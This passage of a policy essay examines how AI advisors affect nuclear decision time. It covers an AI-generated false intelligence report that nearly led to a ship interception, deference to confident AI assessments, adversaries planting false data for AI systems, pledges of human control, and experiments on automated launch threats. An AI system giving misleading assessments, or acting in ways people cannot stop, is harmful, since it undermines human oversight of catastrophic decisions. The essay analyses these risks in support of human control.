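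That war also produced the best public example of bad advice from AI. In the spring, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, as CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

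Biddle's headline is probably overstated, since China might have responded to the seizure of a ship in many ways short of war. But a language model's error got past an analyst and into operational planning, and people caught it only because there was still time before the operation.

### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that using AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because AI can recognize patterns faster than people can. But in a missile attack, faster detection would add little time, because the missiles' flight time limits how long leaders have to decide.

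Most of the time AI could save is in assessing the warning. Officers have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is real. If software cut that to one, a president with six minutes to decide would have eight or nine. But the extra minutes would come from the people best able to catch a mistake, as American officers did in 1980. It might be better to let the officers keep their three or four minutes and use AI to check more in that time.

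AI could help more by preventing false alarms, since a president needs no time to decide about an alarm that officers have already dismissed. The remaining alarms would be more likely to be real, as in the earlier illustration of a crisis week. Officers would be right to trust them more, but would have less practice at doubting them. A low rate of false alarms in calm years also might not last in a crisis. Messmer points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists to train a system on, so it could misread unfamiliar signals.

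Commanders could also use the saved time to act sooner. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage", which means deciding faster or better than the enemy. If both sides use AI to move faster, neither leader gains time. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy that treats AI adoption as a race. One panelist at the February meeting argued that slowness can be useful, because diplomacy between people takes time and gives both sides a chance to hold back.

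A rival's AI can also shorten decision time if it finds submarines or mobile missiles that used to be hidden, and better analysis of warnings would not make up for the lost time.

### An illustration: the same advice with three deadlines

Suppose an AI advisor tells a president that a rival is about to fire nuclear missiles at an allied air base. It gives this an 80% probability and recommends destroying the launchers first. In one version the rival will fire in ten minutes, in another in six hours, and in the third in six days. **The scenario is invented, and the table is a rough judgment of what a competent staff could do.**

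| What the president could do | Ten minutes | Six hours | Six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the advice | A one-page summary | The full assessment and a list of its sources | The full assessment and earlier versions, to see what changed |
| Question its assumptions | Ask one or two questions | Have staff rerun it without the doubtful reports | Test other explanations, such as a military exercise |
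| Check the raw data | Almost impossible | Have analysts reread the main intercepts and photographs | Collect new photographs and see whether the launchers have moved |
| Get a second analysis | At most, ask another AI system | Use a small team working without AI | Use several agencies and perhaps an ally |
| Hear dissent | Only from people already on the call | Assign someone to argue against the strike | Let advisers argue, go away and reconsider |
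| Contact the adversary | Send a message, probably without getting an answer in time | Exchange several messages | Negotiate and watch whether the rival does what it promised |

If the briefing takes three of the ten minutes, and choosing a strike and confirming the president's identity take another two, five minutes are left. Asking two questions and getting careful answers could use all five. The president could learn that the 80% figure depends mainly on one intercepted message, but nobody would have time to check the message.

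Six hours would be enough for most of the basic checks, which could catch an invented source or a misread photograph. The second analysis would need to be somewhat independent of the first, because another AI system that used the same data could repeat the mistake, and an enemy might have planted false data for both systems to find. *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) lists an adversary's use of AI to expose decision makers to disinformation as one of the main subjects for research.

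With six days, the president could also wait for evidence that did not exist when the advisor made its forecast. Kennedy's advisers spent some of their time this way in 1962, as new photographs arrived. But if the forecast is right, the rival could use the delay to hide its launchers or prepare more of them.

When an AI advisor predicts that a rival will fire in ten minutes, it also supplies the deadline for the president's decision, and the timing may be the least reliable part of the prediction. Radar can confirm a deadline set by the flight time of missiles already in the air, but not one based on a forecast. A president should therefore ask what the deadline is based on before skipping any checks.

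### Blind spots that more time may not fix

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation, or overwhelming leaders with information.

More decision time would help against fast escalation, but it might not help much with information overload. A president with six hours and two hundred pages of AI-generated analysis could know less about a crucial intercept than one with the same time and ten pages. An AI advisor could shorten the reading, but it would also determine what the president did not see.

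Psychological biases can persist even when leaders have more time to decide. Slovic is known for research on psychic numbing, the tendency to feel little more concern about a million deaths than about far fewer. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists four other biases that affect leaders, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is unjustified confidence in a judgment because the evidence seems to fit together. A well-written AI assessment could strengthen that illusion by making weak evidence look coherent. A leader who read such assessments for six days might only become more certain.

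Erskine and Miller add that people defer to language models partly because the models sound as if they had deliberated. They think this impression is false, and describe the models as simply predicting likely words. That description explains less and less of what the newest models can do, but the worry about deference grows as models improve, because an advisor that is nearly always right is harder to overrule when it is wrong.

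The extra time is therefore most useful if some of it goes to people who have not seen the AI's conclusion. They could look at the same evidence and write down what they think is happening before comparing their conclusion with the AI's.

### What pledges of human control cover

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define control or provide for inspections. The Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* traces the statement to unofficial talks that included leading Chinese and American AI experts, and suggests turning it into a pact that Russia would join.

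Messmer describes the 2024 statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, but the two presidents promised less than that. A president who ordered a strike because an AI advisor recommended it would still have made the decision. *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, by Al-Sibai, reports that some experts worry governments will either give AI the power to launch or let leaders become so reliant on it that they follow its recommendation to launch. The statement addresses the first danger but does little about the second, since a leader could comply with it after thinking for ten seconds.

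American policy goes slightly further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, which covers warning and advice, at least on paper. The annual defense law that Congress passed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That principle applies to the last steps of a launch, when crews turn their keys. Neither document specifies how much time the people involved should have.

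Shortly before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Russia seemed as though it might join a pledge to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on November 11 that the three countries were discussing such a mutual commitment. According to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), the negotiators wanted an agreement on controlling the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. They had turned to AI after harder subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, largely dropped off the agenda.

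The declaration of November 19 was much vaguer. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that it covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the old vow about nuclear war. Neither that account nor the one in Arms Control Today mentions a pledge on AI. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders could still take up AI in their planned dialogue on nuclear risks, and the United States and China could do so in the separate dialogue that accompanies their channel for AI incidents.

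A pledge like the one from 2024 would be worth having from Russia, but it would not give leaders more time to decide. The negotiators could also discuss promises that would. For example, each government could promise not to raise its nuclear alert level based on an AI assessment until people had confirmed the main evidence without the system's help. Rivals could not verify this promise, so its main value would be changing each military's own procedures.

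Kimball agrees that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. He proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use, and independent audits. A firebreak would stop an AI system from acting by itself, but it would not slow down a general who accepted its recommendation. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This change would lengthen decision time the most, because it would remove much of the deadline.

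### Reviews that could measure the time people need

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent check of how well a country's nuclear systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take AI into account. She warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that governments can test them adequately.

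Williams also asks what human control means if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. A review could test whether people have enough time, though it would not give them more by itself. Reviewers could plant errors in an AI assessment during a drill and time how long officers take to find them. If most officers needed forty minutes and the procedure allowed four, they would be approving assessments without enough time to check them. The government would then have to remove the AI from that step or change the plans that create the deadline.

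The specialists who met in February discussed something similar. The Federation of American Scientists lists among its policy options a special testing program for nuclear-related AI that would examine how well people and AI perform together. It also wants to keep AI approved for a modest task, such as maintenance, from gradually being used for more sensitive ones.

The results of reviews would mostly be secret, and a government could ignore them. AI companies also update their models often, so a review might describe a system that the military had already replaced. Williams adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI, so a good team of reviewers would be hard to assemble. Still, unlike a pledge of human control, a review could produce evidence about decision time that nobody has yet.

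### Would a machine make a better deterrent?

Some strategists think human delay is dangerous. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that fast and stealthy new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated, AI-based system to guarantee retaliation. An enemy would gain less by killing the president if a machine would retaliate anyway. Such a system could also give more time to the president, who would not have to order a launch before the warheads arrived. But the machine would have to recognize a nuclear attack correctly, and people might be unable to stop it if it made a mistake.

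Automation might also make a country's threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could similarly commit a country to its threat.

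In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to respond at once with at least one nuclear weapon. Some people read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

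The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third put both nuclear threats to 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, in random order. The table shows how people's answers changed when the threat was automated:

| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
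|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points fewer would defy it |
| Estimated chance of an accidental nuclear launch | More than 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

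The legislators thought the automated threat was about as likely to lead to a nuclear attack as the human one, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The difference was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

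These results are evidence that keeping a human in charge can make some threats less effective. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe automated launch systems as incredibly dangerous but warn that governments may be tempted to adopt them to make their threats more effective.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the risks of giving a leader more time. Putin threatened an immediate response in both nuclear versions, so they differed in who would decide but not in how long the decision would take. The threat was also unusually hard to believe, because Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so handing the decision to a machine adds less credibility. An enemy that expects American submarines to survive has little reason to attack just because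 the president might take six hours to respond.

Human delay could matter more for American threats to use nuclear weapons first in defense of an ally, which have the same credibility problem. But a government can make those threats more credible without a machine. In the first study, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Explicit threats also had drawbacks, because they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending.

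A real government would also find it harder to convince its rivals that an automated system was switched on than it was in the experiments, where participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. A real rival would have to take this partly on trust, and might suspect that somebody in Moscow could still switch the system off.

These experiments provide the strongest argument for extending the 2024 pledge to Russia. A promise of human control adds no time to a decision that people already make, but it would constrain a government that wanted to frighten its rivals by leaving the decision to a machine. Russia would have less of such a system to build than most governments because it inherited the Dead Hand.
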